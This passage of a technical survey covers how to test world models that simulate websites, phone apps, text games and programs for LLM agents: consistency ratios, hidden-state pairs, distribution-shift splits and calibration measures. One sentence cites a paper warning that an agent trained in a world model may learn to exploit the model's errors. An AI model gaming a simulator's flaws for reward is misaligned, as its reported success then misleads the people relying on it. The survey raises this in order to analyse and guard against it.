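Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, made both kinds of comparison. They recorded GPT-4o at work in several text environments and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict the responses. Seven agents then attempted tasks both in the real environments and inside the world model, and Li and colleagues replayed the simulated attempts in the real environments. Their summary measure is the consistency ratio:

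$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate when replaying actions chosen in the world model}}{\text{success rate when acting in the real environment}}.$$

The success rates below are averages over the seven agents. TextWorld is a collection of text adventure games.

| Environment | One-step exact match | Success in the real environment | Success inside the world model | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
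|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.60% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The model should do well on ALFWorld, where its error rate is 0.13% per step. For an agent that behaves like the one in the test data, the $H\varepsilon$ limit on the gap between real and simulated success rates is 6.5 percentage points over 50 steps. GPT-4o, which produced the training data, succeeded 58.0% of the time in the real game and 55.9% inside the model. For WebShop, the limit passes 100 points after five steps, so it is uninformative.

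The world model also had help in ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (science experiments), where it received a full description of the initial state that the agent did not see. A booking model with the same help would start with information about whether a card is on file.

TextWorld scores lower than WebShop on exact match but far higher on the consistency ratio. The games can describe the same situation in several ways, so many of TextWorld's exact-match errors are only differences in wording. In WebShop, the main difficulty is that the model has to invent search results, which may include products the real shop doesn't stock. When Li and colleagues began the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A builder could do the same for flights by running the search on the real site, which does no harm, and simulating only the later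 steps.

The WebShop average of 0.67 is one average success rate divided by another, which gives the strongest agents the most weight. The plain average of the seven ratios is 0.59. They range from 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, although the latter figure is based on about one successful replay in a hundred attempts. Li and colleagues attribute weak agents' low ratios to training data that came only from GPT-4o.

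Some ratios exceed 1. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.4% of ScienceWorld tasks directly and on 46.3% when replaying actions it had chosen in the world model, a ratio of 1.07. The simulated attempt is a second try at the task, so it may go better by luck, especially if the success rate is low. With a world model based on Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini went from 7.7% to 9.7% in ALFWorld, a ratio of 1.27. A wrong prediction can also lead the agent to a better plan by chance.

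The ratio compares totals, so it can hide large errors that cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a respectable ratio of 0.88 in ScienceWorld, but it succeeded on 45.6% of tasks inside the world model and on 58.0% when the same actions were replayed. On at least 12% of tasks, the model recorded a failure for actions that worked in the real environment, and a policy trained in it would have received no reward for them. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite error in TextWorld, succeeding every time inside the model but 69% of the time on replay, so nearly a third of its simulated successes were false. Reporting the success rate inside the model alongside the ratio, and matching the results task by task, would expose both problems.

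The ratio also covers only successful attempts. To check whether a second click would buy a second ticket, an agent needs accurate predictions for bad actions, and a model could get many of those wrong and still have a ratio of 1.

### Phone screens that look right

*GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether predicted phone-app screens remain usable as an environment over many steps. Its offline test has 500 recorded sessions of 5 to 20 steps. The world model starts from the real first screen and predicts the screen after each recorded action, using its own earlier predictions as input. An action such as "tap the Save button" counts as supported if the predicted screen has a suitable button anywhere on it. The main score is the share of recorded actions that come before the first unsupported one.

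In the online test, GPT-5.5 acts as the agent on the predicted screens. It attempts 200 tasks across 30 apps, and each task has an ordered list of milestones, such as saving a note and later finding it. The score is the share of milestones reached in order. Some models also take up to three earlier screens and actions as input, and the table gives their results with this history. All figures are out of 100, and "usable" means a screen is readable and intact, even if it is the wrong one.

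| World model | Offline: usable screens | Offline: recorded actions supported | Online: usable screens | Online: milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, writing web code | 99.4 | 15.3 | 99.9 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, writing web code | 99.6 | 16.4 | 99.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.9 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 43.9 |
| Code2World | 96.0 | 9.5 | 97.5 | 32.2 |
| gWorld, 8 billion parameters | 93.4 | 4.8 | 96.4 | 20.7 |
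| Flux.2-dev, an image generator | 94.1 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 1.0 |

Nearly all the screens look fine, but hardly any rollout gets far along the recording. The best offline score, 16.7, corresponds to two steps of a twelve-step session. gWorld produced a plausible next screen about three times out of four in its developers' one-step test, but here it supported less than 5% of the recorded actions.

The offline test is probably too strict. If the recording has the user tap a particular news story and the world model generates different ones, the rollout fails at that point, even if the generated screen would have been good for practice. In the online test, the agent can adapt to whatever appears, which helps explain the higher scores. But that test may be too lenient, because an agent can reach every milestone in a simulated app that works differently from the real one, and Fu and colleagues did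 not replay the agent's actions in the real apps. GPT-5.5, the top-scoring world model online, also served as the agent and the judge, and its own screens may be unusually easy for it to use. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 offline, where no agent is involved.

Giving the world model earlier screens does more to make a rollout look consistent than to make actions work in it. With these screens, Code2World's offline score for keeping track of relevant facts rose from 21.7 to 38.0, but the share of supported actions rose only from 9.1 to 9.5. When Fu and colleagues inspected rollouts that had scored well for consistency, they found mistakes such as a wrong item selected or a saved setting lost. These mistakes are small on the screen and the judge tended to miss them, but they can make the next action fail.

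Fu and colleagues also looked for the main cause of each of 200 failed rollouts by GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2. In about 42%, the model lacked knowledge of the app or of Android, such as what opens when the user taps an icon. Only 33% came from compounding in the strict sense, where a small early error grows. The remaining 25% came from losing earlier information, such as text the user had typed. Better information about each app, of the kind that Trace2Env compiles from logs, might prevent many of the failures that did not come from compounding.

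### Programs that run for a long time

Code allows a cleaner test, because running the program gives the right answer for every line. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined Meta's CWM, which predicts a program's variables line by line, and found that it fails in several ways as programs get longer.

The simplest way for a long rollout to fail is for the model to reach its token limit, since a loop that repeats a thousand times produces a thousand rounds of trace. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, CWM predicted 91.4% of results correctly within a limit of 8,000 tokens. It got 4.5% wrong and hit the limit before the program ended in the other 4.1%, so almost half of its failures came from running out of tokens rather than from a wrong prediction.

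CWM is also weak on text. Rahmani chained simple functions together, feeding the output of each into the next. With numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, CWM was right on every chain of five, though there were only ten chains of each kind. With text, accuracy fell from 75% for chains of two to 25% for chains of five. The individual text functions had an average accuracy of 95.3%, so if errors were independent, about 79% of the chains of five would have been correct. Rahmani's explanation is that language models read text in chunks of several characters, and the same characters can fall into different chunks depending on the text around them. If a program splits "a-.-.b" at every "-.", the model may fail to find the separator, because the chunk that stands for "-." alone does not occur in the longer text. Each function in the chain passes a more unusual string to the next.

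To produce a trace, CWM has to predict both which line runs next and what that line does. The last experiment separates errors in these two predictions. Rahmani gave CWM programs that keep shuffling the values of five variables, for up to 128 steps. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it predicted the wrong next line and then executed that line correctly. When Rahmani supplied the right line at every step, CWM got the final values right 90% of the time after 128 steps. If errors are independent, that corresponds to more than 99.9% accuracy per step.

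A web agent's world model receives each action from the policy, so it cannot make this mistake. Code simulation can often avoid it too. Where a program has no branches, the next line to run is the next one in the file, so ordinary software can look it up and the model only has to predict the variables.

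## Testing the model where its training data run out

Sooner or later a booking agent will open an airline site that no recording covers, or find that a familiar site has a new checkout. A world model may be much less accurate there than in a test made from its own logs. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Five kinds matter here, and each needs its own test:

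1. The task is longer than any in training. To test for this, score steps that come later in a session than any step in the training data.
2. The site or app is new. Keep every session from some sites out of training and test on those sites.
3. A different agent produces the actions. Keep all of one agent's sessions out of training.
4. The software has changed. Train on recordings made before a certain date and test on later ones.
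5. The outcome depends on hidden state. Find two situations that look the same and end differently, and check whether the model gets both right.

If $e$ is the site and $\pi$ the agent's policy, the probability of meeting a particular test case is

$$p(e, h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) = p(e)\; p_\pi(h_t \mid e)\; \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid e, h_t, a_t).$$

A new site changes the first factor, a new agent changes the two middle ones, and a longer task raises $t$. A perfect model would remain perfect under all three changes, because they affect only which predictions it has to make. A software update changes the last factor, so predictions that used to be right become wrong. Hidden state also affects the last factor, which averages over settings the model's input may not show.

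*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that the shift caused by a policy results from optimisation, whereas the environment changes independently of the agent. A new policy is therefore a harder test than it may seem, because an agent trained inside a world model may have learned to exploit the model's errors.

The easiest way to make a test set is to shuffle all the logged steps and hold back a tenth of them. This tests none of the five shifts, because the training and test sets contain the same sites, agents, dates, session lengths and mix of settings. It also leaks test answers into the training data. If a test case is the seventh click of a booking, the page that followed it is part of the history for the eighth click, which has a 90% chance of being in the training data. Splitting by whole sessions stops the leak but introduces no shift. For example, Li and colleagues drew the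 training and test data for *MobileWorldBench* from the same collection of human demonstrations, with a similar mix of apps and actions.

### When the same screen and action lead to different results

Suppose a web page editor has a "Save" button that stores a draft unless a switch in the settings makes it publish the page. The editing screen looks the same either way. If the switch was off in 95% of the recorded sessions, a model that always predicts "Draft saved" will be right in about 95% of test cases drawn at random from those sessions, but it will never predict that an agent is about to publish a page.

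To expose the problem, the tester records a matched pair of sessions, one that turns the switch on and another that opens the settings and cancels. Both then return to the same editing screen, where the tester presses "Save". A deterministic model that receives only the current screen has to give the same prediction twice, so it gets half of the individual cases right and none of the pairs. If the model instead guesses at random, predicting publication with probability $q$, its chance of getting both cases right is at most $q(1-q)$, which never exceeds 25%. A model that also receives the history has the information to get both right.

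In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 800 such pairs in real Android apps. They used 25 templates covering four kinds of hidden state: where a file is, what the clipboard holds, the order of songs in a queue or playlist, and the state of a timer. In one template, one session moves a file and the other cancels the move, and both then return to a search box in the destination folder. Searching for the file finds it only if the move went through. They checked that the world model's complete input was identical for both sessions in every pair. They also replayed both sessions of one pair from each template three times, and all 150 runs gave the expected result.

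The test covered three models with 8 billion parameters each: Code2World, gWorld and MobileWorld-TEXT, which describes the next screen in words. All three normally receive the current screen and the action, but not the history. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which both predictions were right.

| Information given to the model | Code2World | gWorld | MobileWorld-TEXT |
|---|---|---|---|
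| Current screen and action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the full history | 15.6 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| The same, plus hidden state inferred from an agent's memory notes | 35.4 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| The same, plus hidden state inferred by a specially trained model | 77.4 | 76.1 | 59.6 |
| The same, plus the true hidden state | 86.5 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

The zeros follow from the design and don't measure how good the models are. But the models still did worse than they had to, getting 8.6%, 14.8% and 3.1% of the individual cases right when always predicting one of the two real outcomes would get 50%. None of them got any clipboard or playlist cases right, which is understandable because nothing on a blank page indicates what the user copied.

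The last row shows how much of the failure comes from missing information. The same models got most pairs right without retraining once they received the true state. When Liu and colleagues swapped the states within 100 of the pairs, the predictions swapped too. Adding the raw history helped much less, probably because these models had learned only from single screens.

The specially trained model in the fourth row has 2 billion parameters and learned from 2,538 labelled examples. Its training covered the same four kinds of hidden state as the test, so its scores are close to a best case. It also identified both states correctly in nine of ten further cases, which involved settings such as microphone permission or a folder's sort order. But it received a question written for each case, so someone already had to know which setting mattered.

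A model with a record of past actions can still infer the current state incorrectly. Liu and colleagues took sessions in which the user copied, moved or deleted one file but cancelled the operation on another, then exchanged the two files' roles. A general model had to infer the state of one of the files from the history or from memory notes. In 50 to 59 of 100 pairs, depending on the method, it gave the same answer before and after the exchange, and it got at most two pairs completely right with any method. In 51 cases, one system's notes explicitly recorded what had happened to both files, yet the model still inferred the wrong state in 42 of them.

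Inferring the hidden state also helped agents a little. GPT-5.4 with lookahead from Code2World completed 68 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. Adding the inferred state to the world model's input raised this to 70 or 71, depending on the run.

These results apply to models that receive one screen at a time. Qwen-AgentWorld and most other text models receive the full history, so they could in principle get every matched pair right, but no one seems to have tested them on such pairs. A tester should also include cases where the history doesn't determine the outcome. For example, if a colleague turned on the publishing switch yesterday, nothing in today's session shows it, so the model should assign a probability to each possible outcome.

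### When a different agent acts

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues trained two versions of a world model for ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. One version learned from 4,000 sessions by GPT-4o, and the other from 1,000 sessions each by GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Four other agents, whose sessions were in neither training set, then attempted tasks inside each version, and Li and colleagues replayed their actions in the real game. In the table, success rates are percentages and the ratio is the consistency ratio.

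| Agent | Real success | GPT-4o data: success inside the model | GPT-4o data: success on replay | GPT-4o data: ratio | Mixed data: success inside the model | Mixed data: success on replay | Mixed data: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 0.49 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8 | 32.3 | 39.0 | 1.06 | 51.3 | 42.6 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 0.84 | 52.3 | 36.4 | 0.84 |
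| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0 | 36.9 | 51.8 | 0.92 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 0.82 |
| Average | 37.2 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 0.83 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 0.91 |

Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data are crucial, citing GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. This is plausible, because a weak agent tries things that GPT-4o would not, and the results of those actions are rare in data from GPT-4o alone. But the evidence is weaker than the ratios make it look. GPT-4o-mini's gain seems to amount to about eight more successes in 195 tasks, which could be chance. Across the four agents, the success rate on replay rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. The average ratio rose mainly because GPT-4o-mini succeeds so rarely that a few extra successes raise its ratio a lot.

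The success rate inside the model rose much more, from 25.9% to 43.5%. The version trained on GPT-4o data alone predicted too few successes for the new agents, and the mixed version predicted too many. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 52.3% of tasks inside the mixed version, but the same actions worked on only 36.4% when replayed in the real game. The mixed version may therefore be worse for training a policy, since the policy would receive rewards for attempts that fail in the real game.

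Training on mixed data also did not reliably help the agents that supplied the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75 after its sessions were added to the training set, although this too could be chance. GPT-4o's ratio stayed at 0.76 when the training set contained a quarter as many of its sessions, so replacing some of its data with other agents' data did no visible harm.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple design for repeating this test elsewhere. The experimenter trains the world model only on one agent's sessions, then uses it to estimate how well another agent would do. Repeating this with several pairs of agents would show whether the estimates become less accurate as the two agents' behaviour diverges.

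### New rooms, new sites and new kinds of software

Li and colleagues also tested their ALFWorld model in rooms with new layouts and in new types of room. In both cases, agents succeeded about as often inside the model as in the real game. This shows that the model had learned more than the layouts in its training data. But the model received a full description of each new room at the start, and the rules of the game stayed the same. A new airline site has no such description and may have different rules.

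Li and colleagues also trained one model on several environments together, with 1,000 sessions from each. It was generally more accurate than models trained on a single environment, especially for TextWorld and WebShop, though not for StableToolBench, a collection of calls to software tools. This suggests that varied data help, but each test environment was also in the training mix, so the experiment covers none of the five shifts.

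*Qwen-AgentWorld* went further in separating training from test data, taking no test cases from any source used for training. For the text environments, the agent in the test sessions was usually Claude Opus 4.6. The test therefore covers new tasks and, to some extent, new sites and a different agent together. It includes no matching score on familiar sources, so it can't show how much the change of source reduces accuracy.

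The training helped more on some unfamiliar sources than on others. The larger model's score rose from 30.8 to 37.8 on search and from 60.9 to 67.9 on desktop systems. On websites it rose only from 48.6 to 51.0, still below the score of Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, at 54.7. On tools used through the Model Context Protocol, it stayed at about 68.

The team's clearest test of an unseen kind of environment is the experiment that used only terminal data for reinforcement learning. Scores rose on search and software repositories, and from 53.5 to 58.5 on Model Context Protocol tools. But the starting model was unusually weak, scoring 32.8 on terminals. Training raised that score to 47.0, while the released Qwen3.5 model of the same size scored 46.1 on the team's benchmark without any world-model training. If the two tests are comparable, much of the terminal gain may be general ability that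 the released model already had. The same may be true of the gain on Model Context Protocol tools, where the released model scored 57.9. Transfer looks more convincing on software repositories, where the terminal-trained model scored 63.5 and the released model 47.6, and on search, where they scored 32.0 and 26.0.

The Qwen team also used the model to simulate tasks on OpenClaw, an agent platform absent from its training data. They measured how much agents improved there, but not how accurate the model's predictions were.

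Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained a model on more than a million interaction records, with most of the web data coming from live sites. Its largest version scored 71.0 out of 100 for factual accuracy on their benchmark, close to Claude Opus 4.1's 71.3. They kept the test sessions out of training but generated them with the same pipeline as the training data, and they don't report separating the training and test data by site. The score therefore shows how well the model performs on the kinds of site it was trained on.

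The WebWorld paper also tests its model on desktop software, games, code and online services, after further training on 1,500 or 3,000 examples of each. With 1,500 desktop examples, the model scored 0.705, compared with 0.322 for an ordinary Qwen3 model trained on the same examples. These scores show how quickly WebWorld adapts with further training, but they don't measure its accuracy on software it has never seen.

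In the same paper, Xiao and colleagues ran the WebShop model from *From Word to World* on their benchmark, where it scored 7.0, compared with 26.9 for an untrained Qwen3 model of the same size. They attribute the low score mainly to format, because the WebShop model writes pages as a simplified stream of text and the benchmark requires other formats. Such a score shows almost nothing about whether the model understands new sites unless the tester converts the model's output and the benchmark's pages to the same format.

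Zheng and colleagues tested the phone model Code2World on AndroidControl, the source of its training data, and on GUI Odyssey, which has different devices and tasks that span several apps. The two scores allow a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar data, although the apps, devices and type of task all change together. Accuracy may also not be what matters most to an agent. On 14 unseen Korean apps, *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) found that ranking actions using predicted screens worked less well than ranking them by the agent's own confidence.

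### After an update, and beyond the longest recording

So far, software updates have been used to test agents' memories but not world models' predictions. *SKILL.nb* (2026) moved 180 tasks on GitLab, a code-hosting site, from version 15 to versions 16 and 18.9, which changed the page structure and the order of steps but not the tasks. Relying on memories from version 15 made agents do worse. *REBASE* (2026) found a similar problem in nine phone apps, where click paths recorded on the old versions failed silently on the new ones.

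Outdated knowledge is also hard to recognise. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) trained models to judge whether advice about an app still applied after an update. They scored 91 out of 100 on advice that was still valid, but only 59 on advice that was partly out of date and 64 on advice they should have ignored. A world model trained before an update has the same kind of outdated knowledge in its weights, so it will probably predict the old checkout without any sign that the prediction is out of date.

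The GitLab design would work for a world model with little change. The tester runs the same actions on each version of the software and scores the model's predictions against the pages that appear. If the tester hosts the site, its content stays fixed. On a live airline site, prices and flights change every day, and a model can get those wrong even if the software is the same.

The effect of length also needs to be isolated. In a rollout, accuracy falls partly because errors compound, so a test of length alone should supply the real history before every prediction. Xiao and colleagues do this for sessions of more than 10 steps, where their largest model scored 77.0, higher than its overall average. But the training data included sessions of up to 30 steps, so this doesn't test lengths beyond training. Liu and colleagues varied the history from 4 to 32 steps, and their trained model identified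 the hidden state correctly in 90% of cases at the shortest length and 85% at the longest. This is encouraging, but identifying the hidden state is only one part of making a prediction.

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) varies the length of the sessions used in training to stop the model from overfitting to histories of a fixed length. It also replaces some long passages with a note that text is missing, so that the model learns to work with incomplete histories.

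### A test plan

A builder should start with a baseline of recent sessions that are no longer than those in training and use an agent and sites from the training data. Each later test should change one of these conditions and keep the others as close to the baseline as possible. A new agent may also visit new pages and take more steps. Comparing the two agents on the same sites, at the same point in a session, reduces these differences.

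| Split | What stays out of training | Accuracy curve to report | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By site | All sessions from the test sites | Accuracy on the test sites as the number of training sites grows | New rooms in ALFWorld; Code2World on GUI Odyssey |
| By agent | All sessions by the test agents | Accuracy for each agent, from weakest to strongest | Mixed-agent training in ScienceWorld |
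| By date | Everything recorded after a cut-off date | Accuracy by software version, or by months since the cut-off | None for a world model |
| By length | All sessions above a chosen length | Accuracy by step number, with real histories | None for websites or apps beyond the training length |
| By hidden state | The matched pairs | Share of pairs with both predictions right, by steps since the setting changed | 800 pairs in Android apps, without this curve |

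For the split by site, the number of sites matters more than the number of steps, because errors on one site tend to go together. With $k$ sites, $m$ steps from each and a correlation $\rho$ between errors on the same site, the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent steps. Twenty sites with 50 steps each give 1,000 steps, but if $\rho$ is 0.2 they are worth only about 93. A hundred sites with 10 steps each are worth about 357. The same reasoning applies to agents, and a test with four of them can't say much about a fifth.

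The tests by date and by length are the clearest gaps. There seem to be no published results on how a world model's accuracy changes after a real software update, or on how well it performs on websites and apps once the real history is longer than any in training. The split by site has only partial results, since no published test seems to compare familiar and unseen websites while keeping the agent, date and session length the same. For an agent that books flights, the test by date is probably the most urgent, because the airline can change its checkout at any time without notice.

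## Checking whether the model knows when it is wrong

If an airline changes its checkout overnight, the agent can still avoid acting on outdated predictions, provided that the world model's confidence falls on the new pages. A payment form predicted with 55% confidence is a reason to check for a saved card before clicking, and one predicted with 99% confidence is a reason to go ahead. This helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If $c$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, calibration requires

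$$P(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every confidence level $p$ that the model uses.

### Choosing an event

A model that writes whole pages spreads its probability over many wordings of the same outcome. Suppose it gives 15% to each of four purchase confirmations, such as "Booking confirmed" and "Your flight is booked", and 40% to a payment form. The form is the most likely single page, but a purchase is the more likely outcome, at 60%. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of exact wordings.

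The builder therefore has to choose an event first, such as "the click charges the card" or "the command succeeds". If $E$ is the set of all observations in which the event happens, its probability is

$$P(E \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{o \in E} p_\theta(o \mid h_t, a_t).$$

There are too many possible pages to list, so evaluators estimate an event's probability by sampling predictions and counting how many show the event. Similar meaning isn't enough to group pages together. Two booking confirmations may differ only in the travel date, yet one of them may be a 400-euro mistake. A model's calibration can also vary between events, so each event that matters to the agent needs its own test.

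### Measuring the gap

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that were right. With $n$ predictions in total and $n_m$ in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|.$$

If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 75 are correct, the gap is 15 points and the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome,

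$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. A third measure, AUROC, ignores the size of the confidence figures and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

The table compares three models that each get 75 of 100 predictions right.

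| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 75% for all 100 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 95% for 60 (57 correct), 45% for 40 (18 correct) | 0 | 0.128 | 0.82 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but the agent can't use its confidence to decide which predictions to doubt. Lin and colleagues found a real case of this when they had Llama 3.1, a small open model, play ALFWorld and forecast at each step whether it would finish the task. Its AUROC was 0.293, so it tended to forecast success with more confidence when it was going to fail. They then recalibrated the forecasts, which means adjusting the figures to match observed results. The ECE fell to zero because the adjustment had replaced nearly every forecast with the average success rate.

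ECE also needs plenty of data. In a bin of ten predictions, even a perfectly calibrated model typically shows a gap of about ten points by chance.

### Where the confidence comes from

There is little direct evidence on how well calibrated language agents' world models are. The most complete figures come from two text games, and there seem to be none for websites or code. Much of the evidence below comes from agents' forecasts of their own success or from models of simulated robots.

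**Likelihood.** The cheapest source is the probability that the model gives to its own output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, use it in WorldEvolver, a system that predicts the next observation with a general language model and a memory that it updates as it goes. For a prediction of $n$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the confidence is

$$q = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h_t, a_t)\Big),$$

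the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On ALFWorld, $q$ averaged 0.99 while the predictions' average word overlap with the real observation (F1) was 0.76. On ScienceWorld the figures were 0.98 and 0.61. The ECE, with F1 in place of accuracy, was 0.23 and 0.37.

These gaps aren't strictly calibration errors, because neither $q$ nor F1 is the probability or frequency of a definite event. Averaging over tokens also hides a low probability on a decisive word. If a model assigns 100% to 49 tokens and 50% to the one that determines whether a command works, $q$ is still 0.986. Zhang and colleagues use $q$ only to rank predictions, which it does moderately well. In pairwise comparisons, the prediction with the higher $q$ was also the more accurate one in 66% of cases on ALFWorld and 70% on ScienceWorld.

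**Stated confidence.** A builder can also prompt the model to state a probability. This works with commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities, and the prompt can name the event directly. But a more capable model may give less well-calibrated probabilities. Lin and colleagues gave the same 300 trivia questions to agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and on Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, and prompted each to estimate how likely its final answer was to be right. Gemini was right more often (72% against 66%), but its estimates were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.25 against Qwen's 0.13.

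**Agreement across samples.** An agent can estimate the probability the model gives an event by sampling several predictions and counting how many show it. This requires only repeated calls to the model, but it easily misses rare outcomes. If the model gives a 5% chance that a click charges the card, ten samples will all show a harmless page 60% of the time, and getting that below 5% takes 59 samples. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds that samples can differ because the model is unsure of the present state or because the environment is random, and the agent can't tell which. The agent can resolve only the first kind of uncertainty by looking around before acting.

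**Ensembles.** Here the builder trains several models separately and measures how much they disagree. This separates missing knowledge from uncertainty that all the models recognise. If $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the average runs over the models,

$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average } H(\text{prediction}) + \text{disagreement}.$$

Suppose two models both give a 50% chance of a purchase. Their average prediction has one bit of uncertainty, none of it from disagreement between them. If one model gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50%, but the whole bit comes from disagreement, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer.

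In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of models on data from only one of two slot machines. The models' predictions disagreed with each other about ten times as much for the other machine. These models predict numbers, though, and training several large language models would be expensive.

**A trained reliability model.** The last option is to train a separate model, or an extra output on the world model, to estimate whether a prediction is right. The training labels come from comparing logged predictions with real outcomes, and the builder can choose which event to predict. The closest test on phone apps is in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, where Tang and colleagues trained a scorer to judge whether an action is right, rather than whether a predicted screen is right. Part of its training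 was to estimate the probability that each action was correct. Without that part, the scorer was less well calibrated and the agent's success rate on AndroidWorld was 6.0 points lower.

Many of these methods may fail in unfamiliar situations. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that uncertainty estimates read from a model's predictions stay low even for things the model has never experienced. The paper's alternative, LucidWM, learns an uncertainty value for each predicted state and accumulates it over a rollout. It detected when the world had changed and when a rollout was drifting, while the existing measures in the comparison barely moved or moved the wrong way. LucidWM predicts compact internal states instead of text, so it may not carry over to language models. But the finding about existing measures suggests that the model's confidence might not drop after the overnight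 checkout change.

### Small gaps over many steps

Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to each of ten independent steps. This implies a $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ chance that all ten are right. If each step is really right 85% of the time, the chance is only about 20%, so a 10-point gap per step becomes a 40-point gap over the whole chain.

Lin and colleagues measured this effect with chains of four questions drawn from maths and trivia datasets. They multiplied a model's confidence in its four answers and compared the product with how often all four were right. ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. A small model trained to combine the four confidences into one forecast removed most of the error. The experiment measured a model's confidence in its own answers rather than a world model's confidence in its predictions, but multiplying the step confidences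 of a rollout would magnify overconfidence in the same way.

Even if the predicted probability of success is perfectly calibrated at every step, multiplying those probabilities can give the wrong answer for the whole rollout, because the steps may depend on each other. In Lin and colleagues' example, two steps each succeed half the time, so multiplying gives 25%. But the real chance is 50% if both succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. When an agent makes a booking, an expired login could similarly make several steps fail together. It is therefore safer to forecast the result of the whole rollout directly and check those forecasts against real outcomes.

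Calibration can also change during a task. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The model's forecasts of its own success were on average 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Pooling the steps lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so a builder should report average confidence minus accuracy at each step number, keeping the sign.

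### Why the chosen action looks too good

A planner doesn't choose actions at random. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. This happens even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose four actions have the same true value $v$, and the estimate for action $i$ is $\hat{V}_i = v + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner takes the highest estimate, and on average

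$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{V}_i\big] \approx v + 1.03\,\sigma.$$

If each action would succeed 80% of the time and the estimates have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 points, the chosen action will appear to have about an 85% chance of success. The bias grows from $0.56\sigma$ with two actions to $2.5\sigma$ with a hundred, so considering more actions makes it worse. It disappears if all the errors are identical, because no action is then overestimated more than another.

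Even an ECE of zero over all candidate actions doesn't rule this out. Suppose a fare is sold out half of the time, and all four ways of booking it work when it is available and fail when it is sold out. The world model predicts either a 90% or a 10% chance of success for each action separately, and the outcome it rates more likely occurs nine times out of ten. It is perfectly calibrated across all actions, since those given 90% succeed 90% of the time and those given 10% succeed 10% of the time.

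The planner looks for an action with a 90% forecast. If the fare is available, it almost always finds one. If the fare is sold out, each forecast still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the four is wrong with probability $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$, and the planner picks it. Among the chosen actions with a 90% forecast, the success rate is therefore

$$\frac{1 - 0.1^4}{(1 - 0.1^4) + (1 - 0.9^4)} = 74\%.$$

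With sixteen candidates it would be 55%.

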